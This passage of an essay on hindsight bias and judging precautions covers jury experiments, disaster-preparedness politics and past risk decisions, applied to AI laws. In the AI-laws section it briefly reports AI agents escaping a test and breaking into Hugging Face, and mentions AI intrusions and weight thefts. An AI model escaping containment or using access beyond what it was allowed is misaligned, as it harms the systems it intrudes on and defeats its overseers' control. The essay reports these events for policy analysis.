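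Leadership may also help. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that research coauthored by Madsen found NASA recognized more of its near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals like efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance. The study used NASA's records rather than an experiment, so something else about those projects may explain the difference.

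People can take the intrusions by AI models since California passed SB 53 as proof that developers contain such problems before anyone gets hurt, or as a sign that only luck kept the damage small. Mandatory incident reports could therefore make the public less careful if they mention only that nobody was injured. A report that explains what would have had to go differently for people to die is more likely to have the intended effect. The experiments on near misses also count against the Illinois exemption for thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, since people learn least from such events on their own.

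### A flood before a jury

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied the question in a mock courtroom. They adapted a real case from Buffalo, New York, described in Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. On a January night in 1959, ice tore a 400-foot grain freighter from its moorings. The freighter knocked a second ship loose, and both drifted into a bridge that the operators had failed to raise in time. The ships and ice dammed the river, which flooded for miles.

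In the experiment, 76 Stanford undergraduates watched a slide show with a half-hour recording by actors. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to employ an operator in winter, when there is no river traffic. An operator would cost $100,000 a year. If ice or debris dammed the river under the bridge, the flood would cause $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator is therefore worthwhile if the yearly probability of a preventable flood is above 10%, a figure that all the students received.

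Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. The others heard the same witnesses at a trial. The city had not hired an operator, the river had flooded a bakery during the first winter, and the owner was suing. The judge told the students at the trial that the law required them to judge by the information available when the city made its decision. On the committee, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire an operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) found the city at fault for not hiring one. The students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the yearly probability of a flood.

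The evidence in the case suggests that the committee was the more accurate group, though Kamin and Rachlinski admit that it could have been the biased one, since people might underestimate dangers that have not happened yet. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, or about 8% of them, and never as high as the new bridge. A flood also needed ice, debris or a loose boat to get stuck there. One could argue for a figure above 10%, since the bridge was new and the witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose, but an estimate below 10% was at least reasonable.

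About half of the students at the trial heard extra instructions meant to counteract hindsight. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The defense lawyer asked them to imagine an operator sitting in a booth all winter watching for floods that never came. Of the students who heard these instructions, 56% found the city at fault, compared with 58% of the others.

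The experiment was too small to prove that warnings don't work, though writers often cite it as proof. With groups of 25 and 26, a rough 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a 29 percentage point reduction in findings of fault to a 25 point increase. The main result, the gap between the committee and the trial, is more secure but still imprecise, with an interval of 11 to 54 points by the same method.

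The results also call for caution because the students never deliberated as a jury, and the experimenters left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove his case. A trial is also about blame in a way that a planning meeting is not. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that this difference would not help the defendant, since real defendants make their plans in meetings and answer for them at trials.

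Undergraduates are not typical jurors, but the available comparisons suggest that the two groups behave similarly. Kamin and Rachlinski cite an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry, who asked students and adults called for jury service to consider a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. What the police find has no bearing on whether a search was legal, but both groups were more sympathetic to the plaintiff when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence against him.

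If courts treat defendants as these students did, organizations that fear lawsuits will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Legislators who fear blame for a disaster would have a similar reason to adopt rules that are not worth their cost. Near misses have the opposite effect because they make people feel safe and less inclined to take precautions. A legislature could easily do too little while near misses continue and then too much after a disaster.

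### How a bad result leads to blame

The students at the trial may have blamed the city because hindsight bias made them overestimate the probability of a flood, or they may have decided that the city was at fault and then picked a probability to match. Kamin and Rachlinski could not rule out the second explanation. Among the students who found for the bakery or wanted an operator, the average estimate was about 16% before the flood and 18% after it. Among the rest, it was about 7% in both cases. Knowing about the flood moved people across the 10% line but hardly changed the average estimates on either side of it.

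Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, investigated the steps in between with ten preregistered experiments involving 2,043 people. Most of their paper concerns a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river. She took precautions after the river flooded two years ago, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version the water stays low all season, and in the other a storm "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

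After the deaths, people thought the flood had been more likely, the farmer more negligent, and blame and punishment more deserved. The effect was largest for punishment (*d* = 1.18, compared with 0.70 for blame). A statistical analysis suggested that the deaths increased blame almost entirely by changing people's beliefs about the odds of a flood and the farmer's negligence. About two-thirds of the effect on punishment was direct, meaning that the deaths made people want to punish her more, apart from any change in their beliefs about the risk.

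That seems to contradict the social-worker study by Quinn and colleagues, in which the outcome affected ratings of the decision directly. But analyses of this kind are delicate because they rely on correlations between answers that people give one after another. Telling people the odds and measuring the effect that remains is more informative. When Kneer and Skoczen added a courtroom expert who stated that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%, the effect of the outcome on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38, and the effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. When they repeated the experiments with a story about a man who speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted highway, the expert's testimony reduced the effect on blame from 0.52 to 0.40 and on punishment from 1.45 to 1.12. So mistaken beliefs about the odds seem to account for roughly a quarter to a half of the effect, and the rest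 is outcome bias in the strict sense.

In another experiment, 84 people read side by side about two farmers who had made the same choice but had different luck. Most people rated the two equally negligent and equally blameworthy, and 49% treated them alike on punishment. So most people do not think bad luck makes someone more blameworthy, at least when they can see both cases. The people in the bypass replication who said that outcomes should count might have thought differently if they had read both endings.

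Many people seem to believe that worse results deserve more punishment, and there are respectable arguments for that view, such as deterrence. Voters who turn against a legislator after a disaster are partly judging what she did and partly punishing her. If they mainly want to punish her, having acted sensibly on the evidence will protect her less than it would in an academic review.

### Remedies

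The experiments with the farmer allow a rough comparison of several remedies. The table shows how strongly the outcome affected people's judgments under each, measured by *d*, where zero means no effect.

| | Probability of flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| People estimate the odds before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
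| People read both possible endings, then learn which happened | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert states the odds | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| People compare a lucky and an unlucky farmer | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Asking people to estimate the odds in advance helped surprisingly little. None of the reductions in that row was statistically significant, though the method worked somewhat better in the story about the speeding driver. People apparently feel free to revise an estimate once they know what happened, even one they wrote down minutes earlier.

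Reading a second possible ending worked much better. The judge's instructions in the flood trial also asked jurors to think about other outcomes, but they may have failed because the jurors were left to do this on their own and didn't. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier experiments where this method succeeded, people had to state reasons why things might have gone differently, or list facts that supported other outcomes. They suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write out the alternatives. According to their review of the research, it does not help to tell people about hindsight bias, urge them to try harder or pay them for unbiased answers.

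Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the expert worked best. The expert did work best for beliefs about probability, but in both of their stories the second ending reduced the effect on punishment at least as much. They also report that the expert made the effect on negligence "disappear", because it was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated effect was still 0.28 among 169 people, and a larger experiment might well confirm it.

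The expert's influence is also a danger, as Kneer and Skoczen recognize. People who accept an estimate of 5% from one expert may accept 30% from another. After an AI catastrophe, each side could find a witness whose number suited its case, and those witnesses would also know the outcome. An estimate dated before the catastrophe is harder to tailor. The expert in the experiment also gave a single number that nobody challenged, but no one could honestly present a single undisputed number for the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2025.

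Hiding the outcome from jurors would remove outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by Wexler and Schopp to split trials in two, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they learn what harm resulted. They doubt that this is practical, since jurors would guess from the existence of a trial that something had gone wrong. In the Temple Law article, a plaintiffs' lawyer questions whether the split would be fair, and shudders at having to tell a jury about that night in Buffalo without mentioning the freighters or the ice.

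Anyone who assesses SB 53 or the Illinois act now, in December 2026, does so without knowing whether an AI catastrophe will follow. If one does, later judges will know about it, because nobody could hide it from the public. The early assessor may then change her mind, as people did in the experiment with advance estimates, but later judges can still read what she originally wrote. For decisions that have already turned out badly, Baron and Hershey recommend going through the choice again from the decision maker's point of view at the time. That would work better for a legislature that kept a good record.

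### Rules are not single decisions

All these experiments are about individual choices, such as a physician's decision to operate or a farmer's decision to spend her flood budget on kitchens, and the reader learns the result a few sentences later. A law, by contrast, applies to many companies for years, legislators amend it, and its effects are hard to separate from those of other events. The participants also had no stake in the stories, whereas voters often support or oppose a law before they know anything about its results, and may interpret those results accordingly. Aiyer and colleagues mention research by Mackie and Ahn in which good outcomes improved people's view of their own group, while bad ones did not damage it. If partisans treat laws in the same way, a rule's supporters would credit it for years without a disaster and excuse it after one, and its opponents might do the reverse.

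The stories also involve risks of about 5% to 50%, whereas the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe may be 1% or far less. People may respond to such small risks in ways that experiments on surgery and coin-toss gambles wouldn't reveal.

A more serious gap is that hardly any of the stories involve a sound precaution. The city of Duluth never hires the bridge operator, and the farmer never puts up the flood protection. Those results are good evidence that people will be too hard on a legislature that reasonably declined to regulate AI and then faced a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence of how people would judge a legislature that did regulate. The physician who orders the X-ray does take a precaution, but it is worthless. No experiment had people judge a sensible rule that reduced a risk without eliminating it, and none concerned a law about AI.

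Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment using the earlier hypothetical law, which costs $300 million and halves a 2% risk of catastrophe over ten years. One group would rate the legislature's decision without learning the outcome. Another would learn that ten years passed without a catastrophe, and a third that a catastrophe occurred in the sixth year. If people fault safety rules whatever happens, both groups that know the outcome should give lower ratings than the group that doesn't. If the X-ray results are a better guide, only the catastrophe will lower the ratings, and not by enough to make people wish the legislature had done nothing. Detecting a modest effect (*d* = 0.3) would require about 175 people per group, fewer in total than Aiyer and colleagues recruited for the bypass story.

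## Data on how voters and lawmakers treat prevention

Elections show how real voters judge governments that did or did not prepare for disasters, which laboratory stories can't. The best data concern floods, storms and fires in the United States, where the federal government can spend money beforehand, on things like levees and firefighter training, or afterward, on aid to victims.

### Votes for relief

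In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra matched federal spending and disaster damage to the presidential vote in nearly every American county for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, in 2008 prices. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

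They estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election changed the vote for the president's party. Their model compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so permanent features of a county, such as being on a floodplain, couldn't explain the results. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county. On average, the party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain from preparedness spending. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about a seventh of the estimated effect of relief.

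Voters may fail to reward preparedness spending because so little of it goes directly to them. Healy and Malhotra found more support for this explanation than for the idea that the benefits arrive after the president has left office. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term did no better with voters than other projects. Large projects also did no better than small ones. Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Just 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. An AI safety rule gives nobody money, so lawmakers can expect little gratitude for one even if voters have nothing against precautions.

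Two other results bear on outcome bias. Disaster damage alone did not clearly reduce the vote for the president's party, although the estimate was negative. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier work by Achen and Bartels in which voters did punish incumbents for droughts and floods. There was also no detectable sign that voters rewarded preparedness from the previous term in counties that then suffered heavy damage, where they had the best chance to see its value, though by then the White House had sometimes changed parties.

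### Fifteen dollars for one

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They first compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, controlling for earlier damage and relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.105% decrease in damage. Nationwide damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% decrease was worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so an extra 1% cost $6.7 million. The result is $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar in a single cycle.

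A levee keeps working after one cycle, so they added the benefits from later ones. They assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, which come to 17% and 26% over four years. The total is

$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

This figure is much less precise than it looks. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% alone gives a 95% interval of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 of prevented damage would be well worth a dollar of spending. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would prevent less if the government had already paid for the most urgent work. On the other hand, it counts only damage to property and crops, not deaths. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15.

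The calculation was possible only because disasters are common. In 95% of the county records, one or more events had each caused at least $50,000 in damage in the three years before the election. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI catastrophes, because there have been none.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys give a more favorable picture of voters. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino 2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. By the paper's count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3% of the combined spending.

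Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster allocated no more to preparedness than anyone else, whether exposure was measured by respondents' own accounts or by local records of damage and injuries. Information had more effect. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated an extra $5.25 million to preparedness, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings.

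Bechtel and Mannino also described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, on a river that floods once every ten years. Raising the dam's price from $2 million to $14 million lowered average support only from about 68 to 63, on a scale from 10 to 100. These answers may be sensible, since the dam could be good value at every price if it outlasted several floods. But the experiment didn't include a dam that was not worth building, so it can't show whether people would reject an unsound precaution.

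Politicians seem to underestimate this support. For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but the legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports that people in the 2022 study who learned what their state spent wanted about six times as much for both purposes.

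In a 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, Gilens and colleagues made people choose between prevention and relief, since people can easily want more of both. Prevention was the higher priority for 69% and relief for 20%. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Counterarguments made only a modest difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had read only the arguments for prevention rated its priority at 0.80, and people who had also read the arguments for relief rated it at 0.72. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

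They also described a governor running for reelection who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

These results probably overstate support for prevention somewhat. The survey defined it as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which encourages people to assume that it works. Gilens and colleagues looked for confirmation in real votes and found eleven general-election referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of legislature-referred general-election referendums on all subjects in a similar period. If voters had rejected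 one more, the figure would have been 73%, so the comparison shows only that prevention isn't unusually unpopular.

### Why votes and answers differ

Voters can't reward spending they never hear about. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the disagreement, because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while their survey told people exactly what the governor had done. Federal preparedness spending was also too small to decide many people's vote for president. Leaving aside firefighting grants that were mostly about terrorism, it never exceeded $1.59 per person in any of the three-year periods that Healy and Malhotra studied. A vote also reflects the economy, wars and the candidates' characters, while a survey question can isolate one issue.

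Election results therefore show what politicians gain from prevention, but they are poor evidence of what voters want. Surveys show what people favor after someone tells them the facts, but not whether they would learn those facts or remember them on election day. In both kinds of evidence, voters don't seem to punish spending on prevention. Short says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed.

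Publicizing prevention may even win some votes. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to work with local businesses and leaders on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra report that between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in these communities rose 1.9 points relative to the share elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

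None of this tests outcome bias directly. The surveys asked about precautions in general and gave people no result to judge. Nobody asked the same people again, after ten years without a disaster, whether the money had been worth spending. Voters could support an AI safety rule by a large majority today and still decide in 2036 that it had been unnecessary.

### Learning and reacting

Ordinary disasters did not lead to significantly more preparedness spending in Healy and Malhotra's data, but a spectacular disaster can increase it. In January 2005, experts described the weak levees in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including many in places the levees don't protect.

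Katrina had not weakened California's levees. It may have taught people how much damage a failed levee can do, but much of the change was probably a reaction to the pictures from New Orleans. Lawmakers' or voters' reasons for adopting a precaution don't determine whether it is sound, and the bonds could still be a sound decision because the experts had given their warning before the storm.

Enthusiasm prompted by a vivid event tends to fade. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, which exaggerates the fall, but something similar had happened in New Orleans before. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government began a project to improve the city's levees and planned to finish it by 1978, but it was still incomplete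 when Katrina hit in 2005.

Lawmakers also react to vivid events. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their own districts. The change lasted, and it came mainly from members with safe seats. Members who changed their position lost votes at later elections, which suggests that some kinds of prevention are unpopular. If the members had only been learning about the climate, they should have learned nearly as much from a hurricane in a neighboring state. They may have been responding to their constituents' losses, or to having seen the damage themselves.

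### AI laws before and after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. The table shows some of the main AI rules and decisions from before and after the attack.

| Date | Rule or decision |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The European Union adopts the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 |
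| **July 11–13, 2026** | **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** |
| July 27, 2026 | An EU regulation postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and rules on labeling AI content begin to apply |
| September 8–12, 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules and drops its opposition to four California bills; Governor Newsom signs two of them; Senate negotiators draft a bill on developers' duty of care; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace of development |

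The AI Act and SB 53 can't be reactions to the incident, and the European steps of that summer weren't either. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the postponement appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, and eleven days is too short a time for the EU to write a regulation. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and support measures needing more time. The Act had set August 2, 2026 as its general starting date two years in advance.

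The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Fudan University's account of the law says that the rapid rise of generative AI during the negotiations made general-purpose models impossible to ignore, and the final text included duties for them. The Act's principal drafter, Gabriele Mazzini, blames the timing of ChatGPT for some of the law's faults, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. But ChatGPT was also evidence that one model could do many different jobs, so the negotiators were probably learning from new evidence as well as reacting to a vivid event.

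The September decisions followed from the incidents. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that everyone involved cited the same few events. (News reports differ by a day on some of the dates.) Amodei named the Hugging Face breach as one of two developments that had changed his mind. OpenAI may have dropped its opposition to the California bills because it had revised its view of the danger or because it expected worse bills if it kept resisting, and the timing fits both explanations.

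Someone who learns from an event changes her estimates only where the event is relevant, and only as much as the evidence justifies. After the breach, a senator should have thought it more likely that AI agents would escape from another test, but hardly more likely that a model would help someone make a nerve agent. If she came to favor every AI bill more strongly, including those on unrelated dangers, she was reacting to the breach rather than learning from it.

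AI Central similarly complains that the proposed remedies do not match the incident. OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety systems for the test and had failed to isolate it, but the proposals concern audits, outside evaluators and a general duty of care. AI Central adds that large developers can afford these obligations more easily than smaller rivals, and concludes that the proposals are not mainly meant to prevent another escape. The complaint about the mismatch is fair, but the conclusion is too strong, because an evaluator working inside a laboratory could ask how it isolates its tests, and a general duty may be wise if the next failure is different.

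### A threat that did not appear

Some people already call an AI rule needless because the danger never came. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (August 20, 2026), Mike Masnick writes that the AI Act is "aimed at a threat that never really materialized". He means deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. He says fear of them led the EU to require developers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic complied by adding a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in word choice, to all text its Claude models produce. Masnick expects people hostile to AI to use watermark detectors against writers who used AI responsibly, for instance to check or edit their own work.

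His argument does not extend to the Act's rules on catastrophic risk. Article 50, which he attacks, also covers chatbots and systems that recognize emotions, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

Masnick's argument is better than most arguments from results. The labeling rules had applied for only 18 days when he wrote, so they can hardly explain why the earlier years were calm. Deepfakes are also cheap to make, and many people can make them. If they were going to deceive the public widely, several years should have produced plenty of examples, and a lack of examples would be good evidence that the baseline risk was low. The same number of quiet years would be much weaker evidence about a catastrophe with a yearly risk of 1%.

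But the threat from deepfakes probably did appear. Romero-Moreno, in *The enforced technical mandate*, describes a rapid rise in financial fraud using deepfakes. Sexual deepfakes can harm their victims even when nobody is fooled, and an EU ban on AI tools that make them without consent took effect on December 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026). That harm counts against Masnick's claim that deepfakes aren't much of a problem, though it doesn't show that labels help. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, support transparency but warn that a label does not protect people from the most harmful deepfakes.

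Techdirt also criticizes the estimate of risk the EU made when it adopted the law, which is the right kind of criticism to make. Masnick points to a 2019 Techdirt article that predicted deepfakes would prove less dangerous than people feared. Hindsight can't have influenced that prediction, because it was made five years before the law. He also says the EU rushed because it wrongly believed it had regulated social media too late. These criticisms don't yet show that the estimate was unreasonable. One successful forecast doesn't make the opposite forecast foolish, and AI tools improved enormously between 2019 and 2024. The best evidence would be what informed people in 2024 thought about how likely mass deception was and how much harm it would do.

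Masnick's complaint about watermarks doesn't depend on the outcome. If a detector can't distinguish an essay a machine edited from one a machine wrote, that is a drawback however many deepfakes there are. Critics could make such points in advance, and some did. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) found a structural flaw in the EU's labeling code on July 8, before the duties applied.

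Critics can also challenge the risk estimate behind the Act's broader rules without waiting for a result. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, a newsletter article that welcomes the EU's delays, calls the idea that AI poses systemic risks "speculative". That objection is legitimate but incomplete without a probability. A speculative risk might be one in ten or one in a million, and a law that would be well worth the money at one in ten could be a waste at one in a million.

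## Past precautions and risk decisions examined case by case

After a few quiet years, people make the same complaint about many precautions that Masnick made about deepfakes. The complaint is easier to check for older decisions, because their outcomes are known and officials have published much of the paperwork. Three such decisions concern computer repairs, a vaccine and an airliner. Two later decisions, by AI developers, raise the same questions.

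### The year 2000 computer repairs

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so in 2000 many computers might have read "00" as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that payroll systems would fail, and so would lifts, safes and air navigation equipment with dates built into their chips. Some predicted that a chain of failures on January 1, 2000 would wreck the economy.

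The English-speaking countries did the most to prepare for the Y2K bug. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate American repairs in February 1998, and Australia's federal program cost about A$544 million. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at around US$300 billion, and *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), mentions estimates as high as $500 billion. Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems.

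The year 2000 began with little trouble anywhere. The worst early failure in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether the whole thing had been the "biggest global con of all time". Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that, according to the market research company IDC, overstating the problem had cost $70 billion.

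Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, because countries that spent little did about as well as countries that spent a lot. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission told Barton that IDC had made this comparison with places like Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. Quiggin replies that lower dependence can't explain Italy, where computers were widespread, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) makes the better objection that large Italian and Spanish companies did work on the problem, even though their governments said less about it, and that late starters used solutions American and British organizations had already paid for. Quiggin answers that if borrowing worked, Australia should have borrowed too. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have borrowed,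 because someone had to develop the solutions first.

The comparison is good evidence that checking every vending machine added little to repairing the critical systems. It can't show that the critical repairs were unnecessary, because Italy made them too. It also can't show what would have happened if no country had acted. A comparison within the United States avoids some of these problems. Many small American businesses were unprepared, but few reported any trouble. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had glitches and had fixed nearly all of them without the public noticing. Quiggin thinks this approach, which he calls "fix on failure", would have been enough for most systems.

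Quiggin had said much the same in a newspaper in September 1999, so hindsight can't explain his view. His best evidence was that no critical system failed during 1999, although the consulting firm Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to occur that year, when many organizations began their 2000 financial year. He concludes that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. This is too strong, because if the true expectation for 1999 was three failures, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's ratio would then imply five or six in 2000. Even so, five or six failures would not come close to causing economic collapse. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was weaker evidence against a chain reaction at midnight. Quiggin doubted there would be one because accounting software looks both forward and backward in time, so its errors would be spread over many months.

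Whether the precautions were justified therefore depends on when each decision was made. None of the evidence from 1999 existed when Clinton acted, and repairing critical systems was clearly sound. By mid-1999, it was hard to justify continuing to check everything else. But officials had little reason to stop, because anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed for a failure, while anyone who recommended more checks could credit them if nothing went wrong. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's only report on the results was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits.

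An AI rule is unlikely to have a comparison country like Italy. The largest developers sell the same models in many countries, so a precaution that one government requires will also protect people elsewhere.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976 several soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught swine flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The physician Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that the virus was the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic.

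That March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memorandum proposing to manufacture a vaccine and give it to almost every American. He asked for a decision within two weeks, and President Ford agreed to the plan. Russell Alexander, a member of the center's advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine but holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. His suggestion made little impression, according to an account quoted by the blog Thingfinder (2024), and some colleagues remembered only "something about 'stockpiling.'"

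More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the flu never came back. Officials suspended the program in December, after linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. Public health authorities lost much of their credibility. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong, and they published their findings as *The Swine Flu Affair*.

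In the *Reflections* chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticized Sencer for combining two decisions that had different deadlines, not for failing to foresee that the flu would disappear. Manufacturers had to start soon because they needed to buy eggs to grow the virus in, but nobody needed to decide in March whether to inject 200 million people. Sencer could have made the injections conditional on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

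They also objected that nobody had put a probability on a pandemic. Officials told Ford that a pandemic was possible but that its probability was "unknown", so he had no grounds for changing his mind as the months passed without another case. Sencer was proud of refusing to give numbers. Some of the scientists involved estimated the probabilities, but only as a favor to a colleague who was writing a paper. Stallones, whom Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed, summed up the advisory committee's reasoning in a table with four cells, for a pandemic or none and a program or none. Avoidable harm appeared only in the cell with a pandemic and no program. Because the table left out side effects and costs, it favored vaccination however improbable a pandemic was.

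Other unstated assumptions included that one dose per person would be enough and that Congress would not need to pass a law on liability. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress did have to pass one. By the summer of 1976, anyone could have seen that the assumption about liability was wrong, whether or not a pandemic was coming.

Neustadt and Fineberg claim that a staged response would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned, which is the right test for a criticism made after the event. Their evidence is weaker than the claim. Leading skeptics in the states said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but they knew by then that they would never have to prove it. Neustadt and Fineberg concede that they were writing in the "hopeful light of hindsight". Still, the evidence in March 1976 justified manufacturing the vaccine,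 and nobody had made a proper case for injecting it without waiting. There might have been one, since even a 2% chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 could justify extensive precautions.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. On November 7, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. Meanwhile, Boeing began rewriting the software, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019.

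On December 3 the FAA's engineers estimated that if the software was left as it was, even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in its 30-year life, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA let the planes keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

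The House committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, declined to call the decision a mistake. "The decision did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve," he said, according to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*. He defended it based on what the agency had known and believed at the time. He told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, and said it had thought the emergency directive was enough, as Aerospace America reported. His later written answers to the committee undercut his claim about the cause. He acknowledged that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor set off MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive.

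The committee translated the December estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years into one every two years, but that rate applies to a fleet of 4,800 planes, and fewer than 400 were flying. For 400 planes, the rate is one crash every 24 years, or about a 3% chance of a crash in the eight months before the expected fix. (The chance could be nearer 6%, because the fleet would be well below 4,800 for much of its life.) At about 190 deaths per crash, a 3% chance means five or six expected deaths. A regulator could argue that this did not justify grounding hundreds of airliners for most of a year. That argument would be difficult for Dickson to make, because he told Congress that no number of accidents is acceptable.

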